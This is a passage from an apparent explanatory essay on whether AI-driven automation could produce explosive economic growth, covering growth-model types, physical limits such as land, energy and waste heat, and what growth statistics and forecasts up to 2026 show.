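Suppose that the first round takes 52 weeks, that every round doubles technology, A, and that no round can take less than a week. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the generation time reaches its floor after six rounds, just under two years from the start, when technology has risen 64-fold. If each round is only 10 percent shorter than the last, the generation time reaches its floor after 38 rounds, nearly ten years from the start, when technology has risen about 275 billion-fold.

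In both cases A then doubles every week. This growth is extremely fast but exponential, so it is neither Type I nor Type II. The acceleration ends shortly before the model without a floor would blow up, two weeks before if each round takes half as long as the last and ten weeks before if each is 10 percent shorter. The date is a poor guide to how far technology gets by then, because rounds that halve in length reach the floor after only a handful of rounds.

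Ord considers such a path quite plausible for AI. Growth would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as machines took over and shortened each round, and settle into a much faster exponential once rounds reached their minimum length. It would level off only when technology approached some limit. Growth after rounds stopped shortening would be Type I only if each round multiplied technology by a larger factor than the last, as in Li and colleagues' delay model.

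Governments could also impose a limit, such as the speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities that Chan and colleagues propose. If the limit capped the percentage growth rate, the fastest possible path would again be exponential.

### When the type makes little difference

A delay has little effect as long as technology takes much longer than the delay to double. In the software example, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so a three-month delay matters almost from the beginning. With a one-day delay, software would follow the Type II path closely until it was doubling about once a day. By then it would be roughly 300,000 times as good as at the start and only two or three weeks behind that path. If some other limit stopped progress before that point, nobody could tell from the record whether growth had been heading for Type I or Type II.

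The same holds for slower growth with longer delays. On the path with p = 0.5 that starts at 2 percent a year and blows up in year 100, the doubling time of technology stays above two years until year 94. Technology improves about 300-fold over those 94 years, and a two-year delay would have only a modest effect for most of them.

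## Land, energy and physical limits

Even a fully automated economy cannot make more land, sunlight or copper ore. In the earlier models, human labour was the fixed input that limited growth. Automation removes that limit, but natural resources could limit growth in much the same way.

### Land with a 5 percent share

Trammell and Korinek add a single fixed resource W, which they call land for brevity. If machines do all the work, the goods equation becomes

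Y = A K^a W^(1-a)

Here a is the share of income that goes to capital and labour combined, and 1-a is the share that goes to landowners. Land now plays the role that workers did, so capital again has diminishing returns. If technology improves at a steady rate g, the growth rate of output settles at g/(1-a), and output no longer follows a Type I path.

Natural resources currently earn less than 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek see no noticeable rise in that share. With a land share of 5 percent, long-run growth is 20 times g, compared with 1.5 times g when capital's share is one third and people do the rest. If g is 1.33 percent, growth rises from 2 percent to about 27 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek therefore call the loss of Type I growth a technicality when the land share is small. But the economy takes a long time to reach the higher rate. The same equation, with workers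 instead of land, describes the earlier example in which people kept 5 percent of goods tasks, where growth took about a century to rise from 5 to 27 percent.

The same land share does not stop a Type II explosion. Once research uses capital, the feedback between capital and ideas can speed up growth even though capital has diminishing returns. The loop gain must again exceed 1, which here means

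ξ > (1-a)β

With a land share of 5 percent, capital's exponent in research, ξ, must be more than a twentieth of β. If λ/β is one third, that threshold is only 15 percent of λ. In the task model, machines would then have to do about 15 percent of research.

Land still affects the date of the blow-up. In an example with λ = 1 and β = 3, technology initially grows by 2 percent a year and capital already grows as fast as the hyperbola requires. Land then postpones the blow-up from year 50 to year 62 if machines do all the research, and the blow-up moves to year 250 if they do only a fifth of it.

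With fully automated research, Type II growth occurs as long as the land share is below λ/β, or one third. Erdil and Besiroglu express the same condition in terms of the inputs that the economy can accumulate, whose combined exponent in goods production must exceed 0.68. They think existing evidence places it well above that.

### When nothing replaces the resource

If the elasticity of substitution between land and machines is below 1, land puts a ceiling on output, as human labour did in the earlier examples. The ceiling depends on the elasticity and on Z, the technology that makes each unit of a resource more productive, such as seeds that yield more grain per hectare. The table uses an initial resource share of 5 percent and a fixed Z.

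| Elasticity of substitution | Output when the resource share reaches one third | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 times today's | 3.6 times today's |
| 0.5 | 6.7 times today's | 20 times today's |
| 0.75 | about 300 times today's | 8,000 times today's |

The middle column matters because a scarce resource earns a rising share of income. Trammell and Korinek point out that growth slows only once this share is high enough to reverse the condition for Type II, about one third if machines do all the research. If an economy automated everything soon, its growth would therefore accelerate for a while before slowing, though at an elasticity of 0.3 output would not grow much without improvements in Z.

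In the long run, output grows only as fast as Z, so it grows exponentially if Z improves at a steady rate and stops growing if Z stops improving. Research might also raise Z the way it improves other technology. Type II growth would then require λ to exceed β, as it does when machines do only the research. If λ/β is one third, growth eventually fades, and population growth does not prevent this because more people do not mean more land.

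Today's low resource share is weak evidence that this case is remote, because the share might not stay low in an economy that has outgrown improvements in resource-saving technology. Studies usually find that energy and other resources are hard to replace over short periods and easier to replace over longer ones. Trammell and Korinek infer that the share has stayed low only because people kept developing technology that saves resources.

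### Which physical limits rule out what

Physics limits quantities such as energy, temperature and distance. It limits output only if each unit of output requires some minimum amount of energy or matter. The discussion below relies on this assumption until it turns to economic value.

**Efficiency ceilings.** Carnot's theorem says that an engine working between a hot source and a cold one can turn at most 1 - Tc/Th of the heat into work, where Tc and Th are the cold and hot temperatures in kelvin. With a source at 900 kelvin and cooling at 300, the maximum is 67 percent, so a power plant that already achieves 40 percent can improve by at most a factor of 1.7. Aghion and colleagues contrast this with computers, which became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016. If energy conversion is essential, it becomes a slow task that rules out both types of explosion. Fast exponential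 growth remains possible, because the economy can keep building power plants of the same efficiency until it runs short of fuel or sunlight.

**The energy cost of computation.** By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. A fixed power supply therefore limits the number of erasures per second. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses limits on energy, memory and communication to bound the speed at which AI can improve, and derives conditions under which the blow-up integral is infinite. But in models of a software explosion, AI becomes infinitely capable even with a fixed stock of chips, because each operation accomplishes more and more. Landauer's principle rules this out only if every improvement in capability takes some minimum amount of computation.

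Current computing is also very far from this bound. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that fundamental limits allow about 10^40 operations a year on Earth, enough for 10^17 virtual workers, or roughly ten million times the world's population. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, note that actual computers release many times more heat than the minimum, so ordinary engineering will limit computing long before Landauer's principle does.

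**The speed of light.** The volume of an economy that expands into space in all directions can grow at most with the cube of time. To keep energy use growing at a rate r per year, the frontier must move outwards each year by r/3 times its distance from the centre. Beyond a radius of 3/r light-years, it would have to move faster than light. That radius is 150 light-years at 2 percent growth and 10 at 30 percent. After that the growth rate falls, to at most 3 percent at a radius of 100 light-years and 0.3 percent at 1,000. The speed of light therefore rules out both types of explosion, and even a constant growth rate cannot last.

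**A finite stock of ideas.** Research may eventually run out of useful things to discover. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing and write that AI may help the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". In the idea equation, β would have to rise without bound as technology approached its maximum. Growth in a fully automated economy would then become exponential, though possibly very fast. If production also required a fixed resource that machines cannot replace, output would stop growing.

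| Limit | Infinite output at a finite date | Growth rates without bound | Fast growth for a long time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ceiling in an essential task | ruled out | ruled out | possible while energy lasts |
| Energy cost of computation | ruled out if each improvement needs some minimum of computing | same condition | possible while power supply can grow |
| Waste heat on Earth | ruled out | ruled out | possible for decades |
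| Speed of light | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out after about a century at 30 percent |
| Finite stock of useful ideas | ruled out | ruled out | possible while resources last |

### Twelve doublings

Trammell and Korinek put human energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. A 5,000-fold increase is a little over 12 doublings. The table shows how long that increase would take if energy use rises in proportion to output. The last two rows use the two example paths on which growth starts at 2 percent a year. In the first, the growth rate itself rises by 2 percent a year. In the second, p = 0.5 and the blow-up comes in year 100.

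| Growth of output | Years until energy use equals sunlight | Growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 2 percent | 430 | 2% |
| Steady 30 percent | 32 | 30% |
| Type I path | 113 | 19% |
| Type II path | 99 | about 140% |

On the Type II path, energy runs out less than two years before the singularity. By then the economy has grown 5,000-fold and is doubling about every six months. The energy limit keeps output from becoming infinite, but it prevents very little of the acceleration before the singularity.

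At 30 percent growth, the exact amount of sunlight makes little difference to when the economy reaches the energy limit. Erdil and Besiroglu give two conflicting estimates, which leave room for energy use to grow about 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold, and the larger one delays the limit by nine years. Steady gains in efficiency also add little time at that rate. If energy per unit of output falls by 1 percent a year, an economy growing at 30 percent reaches the limit one or two years later, whereas one growing at 2 percent takes about twice as long as it would without the gains.

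Collecting sunlight in space would raise the limit far higher, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts. But this would allow only another 31 doublings, which would take a little over 80 years at 30 percent growth a year.

### Will AI boil the oceans in 67 years?

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate when this heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. If energy use grew by 1 percent a year, it would take 1,000 years. At 15 percent, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, it would take 67 years.

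The method is sound. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the additional heat needed for a given amount of warming can be calculated. A similar calculation in Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* shows that growth of 2.3 percent a year leads to boiling in just over 400 years. The calculation gives 67 years if the Earth starts at 255 kelvin (-18 °C), its temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of 288 kelvin shortens the time to 62 years.

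The growth rate is a much larger problem. Nachtrieb and Smith apply 15 percent annual growth to all 633 exajoules of the world's yearly energy use, although by their own figures AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Electricity is roughly a sixth of total energy use, so AI accounts for about a quarter of a percent of the total and would need 40 years of 15 percent growth to reach today's total. Their computer simulation does track AI separately from other demand, and it shows solar panels covering the Earth's surface around 2100, some 15 years later than the simple formula implies.

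Boiling is also an odd threshold, because people would suffer serious harm long before it. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses two lower thresholds. Warming of about 6 degrees could be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and warming of about 42 degrees could make the planet lose much of its water. The table applies the paper's temperature formula with continuous compounding. In the last column, AI starts at 0.25 percent of energy use and other uses grow by 2 percent a year.

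| Warming from waste heat | Rise in energy use | Years if all energy use grows by 15 percent | Years if only AI's does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 84-fold | 30 | 69 |
| 6 degrees | 520-fold | 42 | 82 |
| 42 degrees | 4,400-fold | 56 | 96 |
| 85 degrees (boiling) | 11,000-fold | 62 | 102 |

With the correction, boiling is about a century away instead of 67 years, and severe damage would come two decades before it. Both dates assume that AI's electricity use keeps growing by 15 percent a year until it has risen more than four million-fold. A few years of data-centre statistics cannot support that assumption, and Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list forces that could slow this growth, including higher energy prices and more efficient chips. Waste heat now adds only 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have emitted.

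The amount of warming also depends on the source of the energy. Fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat, but the Earth would have absorbed about 70 percent of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel anyway. By Balbi and Lingam's equations, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 degrees. That would be a catastrophe, but the oceans would not boil, because the panels would already be absorbing all the sunlight that reaches them. Moving data centres into orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, though Zhu and Zhu warn that a vacuum is a good insulator and that large orbital computers would need square kilometres of radiators. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, add damage from waste heat to a growth model and find that growth continues in the long run only if people deal with the heat.

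Erdil and Besiroglu answered this kind of objection before Nachtrieb and Smith made it. They accept that physical limits will eventually end growth and ask whether this will happen before growth becomes explosive. They think fundamental limits are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century, because the economy is too far from them. Land leaves the least room for growth in their account, but cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land, so output could grow nearly 70-fold at today's density. That would take 16 years at 30 percent annual growth.

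Waste heat limits energy use more tightly than the comparison with sunlight suggests. Without solar power, energy use could rise only 84-fold, rather than by a factor of thousands, if the warming from waste heat were to stay below 1 degree. But at 30 percent growth a year, that rise would still take 17 years, so the limit would eventually end a growth explosion but would not prevent one.

The reply does not show that an economy could build power plants and factories at 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as a separate question about investment. The best precedent they cite is China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent and reached about 15 percent in single years. They also consider a simple statistical rule that, applied to the historical record of growth, would suggest a 40 percent chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth accelerates tenfold. Their own estimate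 is substantially lower, partly because AI workers could multiply quickly even if other inputs were scarce.

### Economic value on a fixed energy budget

If energy use had to stop growing, output could still rise as long as each joule produced more value. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) describe a long dispute over physical limits to growth, often between natural scientists who stress finite resources and economists who expect productivity and substitution to overcome these limits.

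According to Murphy, energy use per dollar of world output has recently fallen by about 1 percent a year. Output grows by about 3 percent a year, so energy use rises by about 2 percent. If energy use stopped rising and the trend in efficiency continued, output would grow by about 1 percent a year. With fixed energy use, a Type I explosion would require efficiency to improve at an ever-faster rate, and a Type II explosion would require the energy needed per dollar to reach zero by a finite date.

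Murphy expects even the 1 percent efficiency gains to run out. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Growth would then have to come from activities that need few resources, such as counselling or trading art. Suppose half the economy is physical and stops growing, while total output keeps growing tenfold per century. The physical half would shrink to 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing relative to income, and one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that the physical share cannot fall below some minimum, and that growth must stop when the share reaches it.

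The first half of this conclusion is plausible, but the second does not follow. A fixed supply of food can keep a constant share of spending if its price rises along with incomes, while the quantity or quality of everything else continues to grow. In the Cobb-Douglas land model, for example, the amount of land never changes and landowners receive 5 percent of income forever, yet output grows without limit. Growth stops only if the resource is hard to replace, so that its share rises towards 100 percent, or if people run out of ways to improve other goods.

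*The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) argues that the second law of thermodynamics rules out perfect recycling and that more efficient technology cannot overcome thermodynamic limits. This means that an economy will always need energy and materials, but it does not limit how much people value what a given amount of energy produces.

Over very long periods, however, the required increase in value becomes hard to believe. Ten thousand years of 2 percent growth would multiply output by about 10^86. Holden Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, calculates that if such an economy filled the galaxy, there would have to be a life billions of times better than a perfect one for every atom in it. He does not call this impossible, but thinks it would require fundamentally re-engineering human experience. At 30 percent growth, the economy would reach the same size in about 750 years.

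## What growth data and forecasts show

An economy heading for a growth explosion should eventually show signs of it in official statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) worked out what those signs would be and looked for six of them in US data. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021, and later efforts to track a possible explosion build on it.

### Nordhaus's six tests

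Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", whose productivity rises at a steady rate. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production, and the economy comes to resemble Y = AK with a rising A. This is the Type I explosion that follows from automating goods production. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and productivity gains of 10 percent a year, the growth rate rises sharply after about 70 years. Growth reaches 20 percent a year, which Nordhaus counts as a singularity, when capital earns about 80 percent of income.

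| Sign of an approaching explosion | US data up to about 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | close to 1, on an uncertain side of it | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | peaked in the 1950s, 1.0 percent a year in 2000-2014 | negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | negative |
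| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | rising, though not for computers in the latest years | positive |
| Hidden gains from computers raise productivity in other industries | no broad acceleration | negative |

Even the two positive results put the singularity far in the future. If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus adds that housing and measurement problems may explain part of the rise in capital's share.

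The tests measure how well past machines replaced people. Nordhaus sees no reason for the elasticity to stay constant over time. An AI system that could do most jobs would raise it, perhaps within a few years, so a value near 1 in data from 1950 to 2015 is weak evidence about an economy with such a system.

In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek reported that one of them had extended Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 in unpublished work and reached the same conclusions. That work also examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, where machines that build machines should show up early, and found little evidence of an explosion there either.

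### The signs in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 US indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because an explosion could eventually lower it. In Y = AK, for example, a rising A means each machine produces more, so the economy needs less capital per unit of output.

On 1 July 2026, six of the 12 indicators were within their normal range, including output growth, productivity growth and total energy use. Four gave "mild evidence" of a transformation: real interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of the importance of computers and software. The lab found "strong evidence" in capital's share of income and in the share of software and research in the capital stock, but no decisive evidence overall.

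The test for a "strong" indicator is weaker than the label suggests. The indicator must lie in the top 5 percent of a range that the lab simulates from data before 2020, with any earlier trend frozen at its 2010 level. Because the trend is frozen, an indicator can qualify by continuing to rise as it did before 2020, and both of the strong indicators continue old trends.

Investment has changed much more. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that in 2024 and 2025 US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. These figures imply that the computing cost of a given amount of AI output fell by almost 90 percent a year. Edwards (2026) reports estimates from the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics for the last quarter of 2025, when US business investment rose by 2.6 percent.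 Investment in computers and communications equipment rose by 61 percent, and total business investment would have fallen without AI.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter infer what investors expect from investment figures. The five largest US technology companies invested 380 billion dollars in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice as high. Wachter and Wachter argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match this spending. In their model, the investment makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a summary of the paper, the model implies that average economic growth rises from 2 to 7 percent. The companies know more about AI than most forecasters do, but investors in railways and the early internet also expected profits that never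 came.

### Population growth over the very long run

Growth has been steady for a century, but over many thousands of years it has sped up enormously. To explain this, the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that before the Industrial Revolution, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Trammell and Korinek point out that an automated economy would have the same feedback loop, with machines in place of people.

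The mathematics is the same too. If people produce everything with a fixed amount of land W, the goods equation is

Y = A L^a W^(1-a)

When population rises in proportion to output, L is proportional to A^(1/(1-a)). Putting this into the idea equation, with research effort proportional to population, gives a power law with

p = λ/(1-a) - β

As in the automated economy with land, growth is Type II if land's share of income, 1-a, is below λ/β, which is about one third. The long-run record roughly fits such a path. In 2020, the researcher David Roodman fitted the record with a growth curve that includes random shocks, and also found that growth had been approximately hyperbolic.

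A commenter in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* gives two reasons not to extrapolate this trend. Acceleration tends to come in long phases, so the relative stagnation of the past 40 years or so should delay any explosion by at least another 20 to 40 years. The past acceleration may also have come from population growth, which now depends on how many children people want rather than how many they can feed.

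Heinz von Foerster's population curve, with its end date of 13 November 2026, illustrates the second problem. Li and colleagues note that it was based on two millennia of data. The table compares the actual world population with a simple hyperbola that has the same end date and starts from the actual 1960 population.

| Year | Hyperbola, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
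| 1975 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 2005 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| 2020 | 31 | 7.9 |

Population was still above the hyperbola in 1975, although its growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s. Anyone who tracked only the size of the population would have noticed the slowdown about two decades late.

The curve's failure shows that a good fit over two thousand years does not guarantee a good fit for another 60 years, and that hyperbolic growth can end long before it reaches a physical limit. It ended because people became richer and had fewer children, which broke the link between output and population. The world had not run out of food.

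The loop's failure is not evidence that a similar loop could not start again. Automation would restore the broken link, because companies can use extra output to create more AI researchers whatever the birth rate. The new loop would produce a Type II explosion only if the returns to automated research were high enough, and population data from before 1960 cannot establish whether they would be.

### How much data an observer would need

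Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer could tell explosive growth from steady exponential growth under very favourable conditions. The observer sees every improvement in AI software as it arrives and knows the initial rate of arrival. Under steady growth, improvements keep arriving at a constant average rate, while under explosive growth each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next by a known percentage. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of improvements, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either case.

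For small improvements, the required number is approximately

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3), with ℓ = p log(1+h)

where h is the size of each improvement and ℓ is the resulting rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate. The evidence accumulates with the cube of n, because later improvements arrive further and further ahead of the steady schedule. The table gives exact results for the software example with p = 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months.

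| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Quality by then | Average time left before blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6 times | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 17 times | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 512 times | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000 times | 0.3 months |

The observer can recognise the explosion with most of the time still left when progress consists of many small steps, but almost too late for it to be useful when the steps are few and large.

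A real observer would need more observations, because papers and product releases record improvements imperfectly and nobody knows the initial rate exactly. Li and colleagues expect that not knowing the initial rate would raise the number of observations required by about 60 percent, though they have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough.

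Telling Type I from Type II is harder still, because it requires measuring whether the acceleration itself speeds up. Suppose three economies start with growth of 2 percent a year, and each growth rate initially rises by a hundredth of its value per year. In the first economy, the growth rate follows an S-shaped path and levels off at 6 percent. The second economy follows a double-exponential path, and the third follows the power law with p = 0.5.

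| Year | Growth levels off at 6 percent | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.20% | 2.21% | 2.22% |
| 20 | 2.42% | 2.44% | 2.50% |
| 30 | 2.64% | 2.70% | 2.86% |
| 50 | 3.09% | 3.30% | 4.00% |
| 75 | 3.64% | 4.23% | 8.00% |
| 100 | 4.15% | 5.44% | infinite |

After 20 years, the three growth rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Recessions and recoveries move annual US growth by about two points, so even a 20-year average is uncertain by almost half a point. Statisticians could not tell the three economies apart at that stage, and by the time the difference became obvious, the third economy would have only a few decades left on its path.

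Trammell and Korinek conclude that the absence of visible effects does not rule out an imminent explosion that starts in research, since theories of this kind predict very little warning in economic data. That is a fair point, but it also means that economic data cannot provide much support for expecting such an explosion until late in the process.

### Explosive production without explosive GDP

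Most of the growth models treat output as a single good, but statistical offices have to combine many. They calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by its share of spending. If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, producing 1 percent more of it raises real GDP by 0.2 percent.

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) shows how this average can mislead. In one example, the economy produces only food, and its quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by 1 percent a year. Extra food becomes less valuable to people who already have plenty, so their spending shifts to music. GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent, even though people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

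Even a Type II explosion can go unnoticed in such an economy. Suppose c units of either good give people satisfaction of c/(1+c), which can never exceed 1, and people start with ten units of each. The number of quartets again grows by 1 percent a year. Food now follows a hyperbola, growing at a rate of 2 percent a year at first and becoming infinite in year 50.

| Year | Food, relative to the start | Growth of food | Food's share of spending | GDP growth |
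|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 2.2% |
| 40 | 5 | 10% | 25% | 3.2% |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Approaching 50 | no limit | no limit | towards zero | towards 4.7% |

Food becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls almost as fast as its growth rate rises. Over the 50 years, measured GDP rises only about 3.4-fold. If nobody had invented string quartets, GDP would consist only of food and become infinite in year 50, but people would be worse off.

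In another of Trammell's models, every good, including the slow-growing one, eventually becomes free and unlimited, each on its own date. Books already work a little like this, since anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like but still has to pay for new novels. By the time a good becomes unlimited, people spend nothing on it and buy newer goods instead. GDP growth in the model stays constant forever, even though production of every good follows a Type II path.

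Trammell suggests that new goods might grow more slowly than old ones because researchers have to divide their time among more products and because producers learn slowly while they make small quantities. Neither reason guarantees slow GDP growth after full automation. Robots that can build everything, including more robots, could multiply extremely fast, which Trammell considers a powerful argument for explosive GDP growth. His median estimate is that growth will peak at about ten times its current rate, but he finds both much lower and vastly higher peaks plausible.

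An explosion that would be obvious in the number of robots or the energy they use might therefore not show up in GDP. This weakens the case for using growth of 30 percent a year as the test of whether AI has transformed the economy.

### Forecasts for the next 15 years

Many people who work in AI expect double-digit growth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30 percent or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

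Moll and Imas dispute these figures in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, but stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. They have also bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

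Their disagreement with the AI companies is not about the technology. Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they show that a textbook growth model can turn it into double-digit growth with innocent-looking assumptions. They doubt that the real economy will meet five conditions together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI can make.
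- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

One recommendation for forecasting growth is to think about income levels before growth rates. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years. Growth of 16.6 percent a year makes people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Considering these levels is a useful check on careless predictions, but a surprising level of income is not evidence against the growth that would produce it.

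The fifth condition is also stricter than necessary, because Erdil and Besiroglu's model with AI workers reaches 30 percent annual growth without any technological progress. The first two conditions are more persuasive. They amount to the weak-link argument, which Jones and Tonetti's accounting of past automation supports, and the shift in spending that holds down GDP in Trammell's examples.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030 without assigning probabilities to them.

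| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with an economy without AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 percent higher |
| Substantial | 8.3 percent higher |
| Extreme | 32 percent higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Workers' share of income drops from 60 to 45 percent, and unemployment among cognitive workers reaches almost 20 percent. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what they expect from AI. Entering the median answers into the model gives a result close to the substantial scenario.

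The size of the effect depends mainly on how many tasks AI takes over and how quickly. Faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1 percent by 2030 in all three scenarios, because physical tasks still limit research and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably a lower bound, since they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason their projections stop at 2030. They note that the muted effects of AI so far fit both the modest scenario and the very beginning of a more extreme one.

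None of these forecasts tests a Type II claim, and neither do Nordhaus's tests. Nordhaus's model assumes that technology improves at a steady rate, so the explosion it describes is Type I. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and Korinek and colleagues state that their model cannot generate a singularity. If the economy were growing by 4 percent a year in 2035, Moll and Imas would have been right about the next decade, but a power-law path with p = 0.5 would still blow up in 2085. Growth of 15 percent in 2030 could also fade as soon as AI ran out of new tasks to take over. Evidence for or against Type II has to come from measures of the feedback's strength, such as the returns to software research, and not from the growth rate in any one year.
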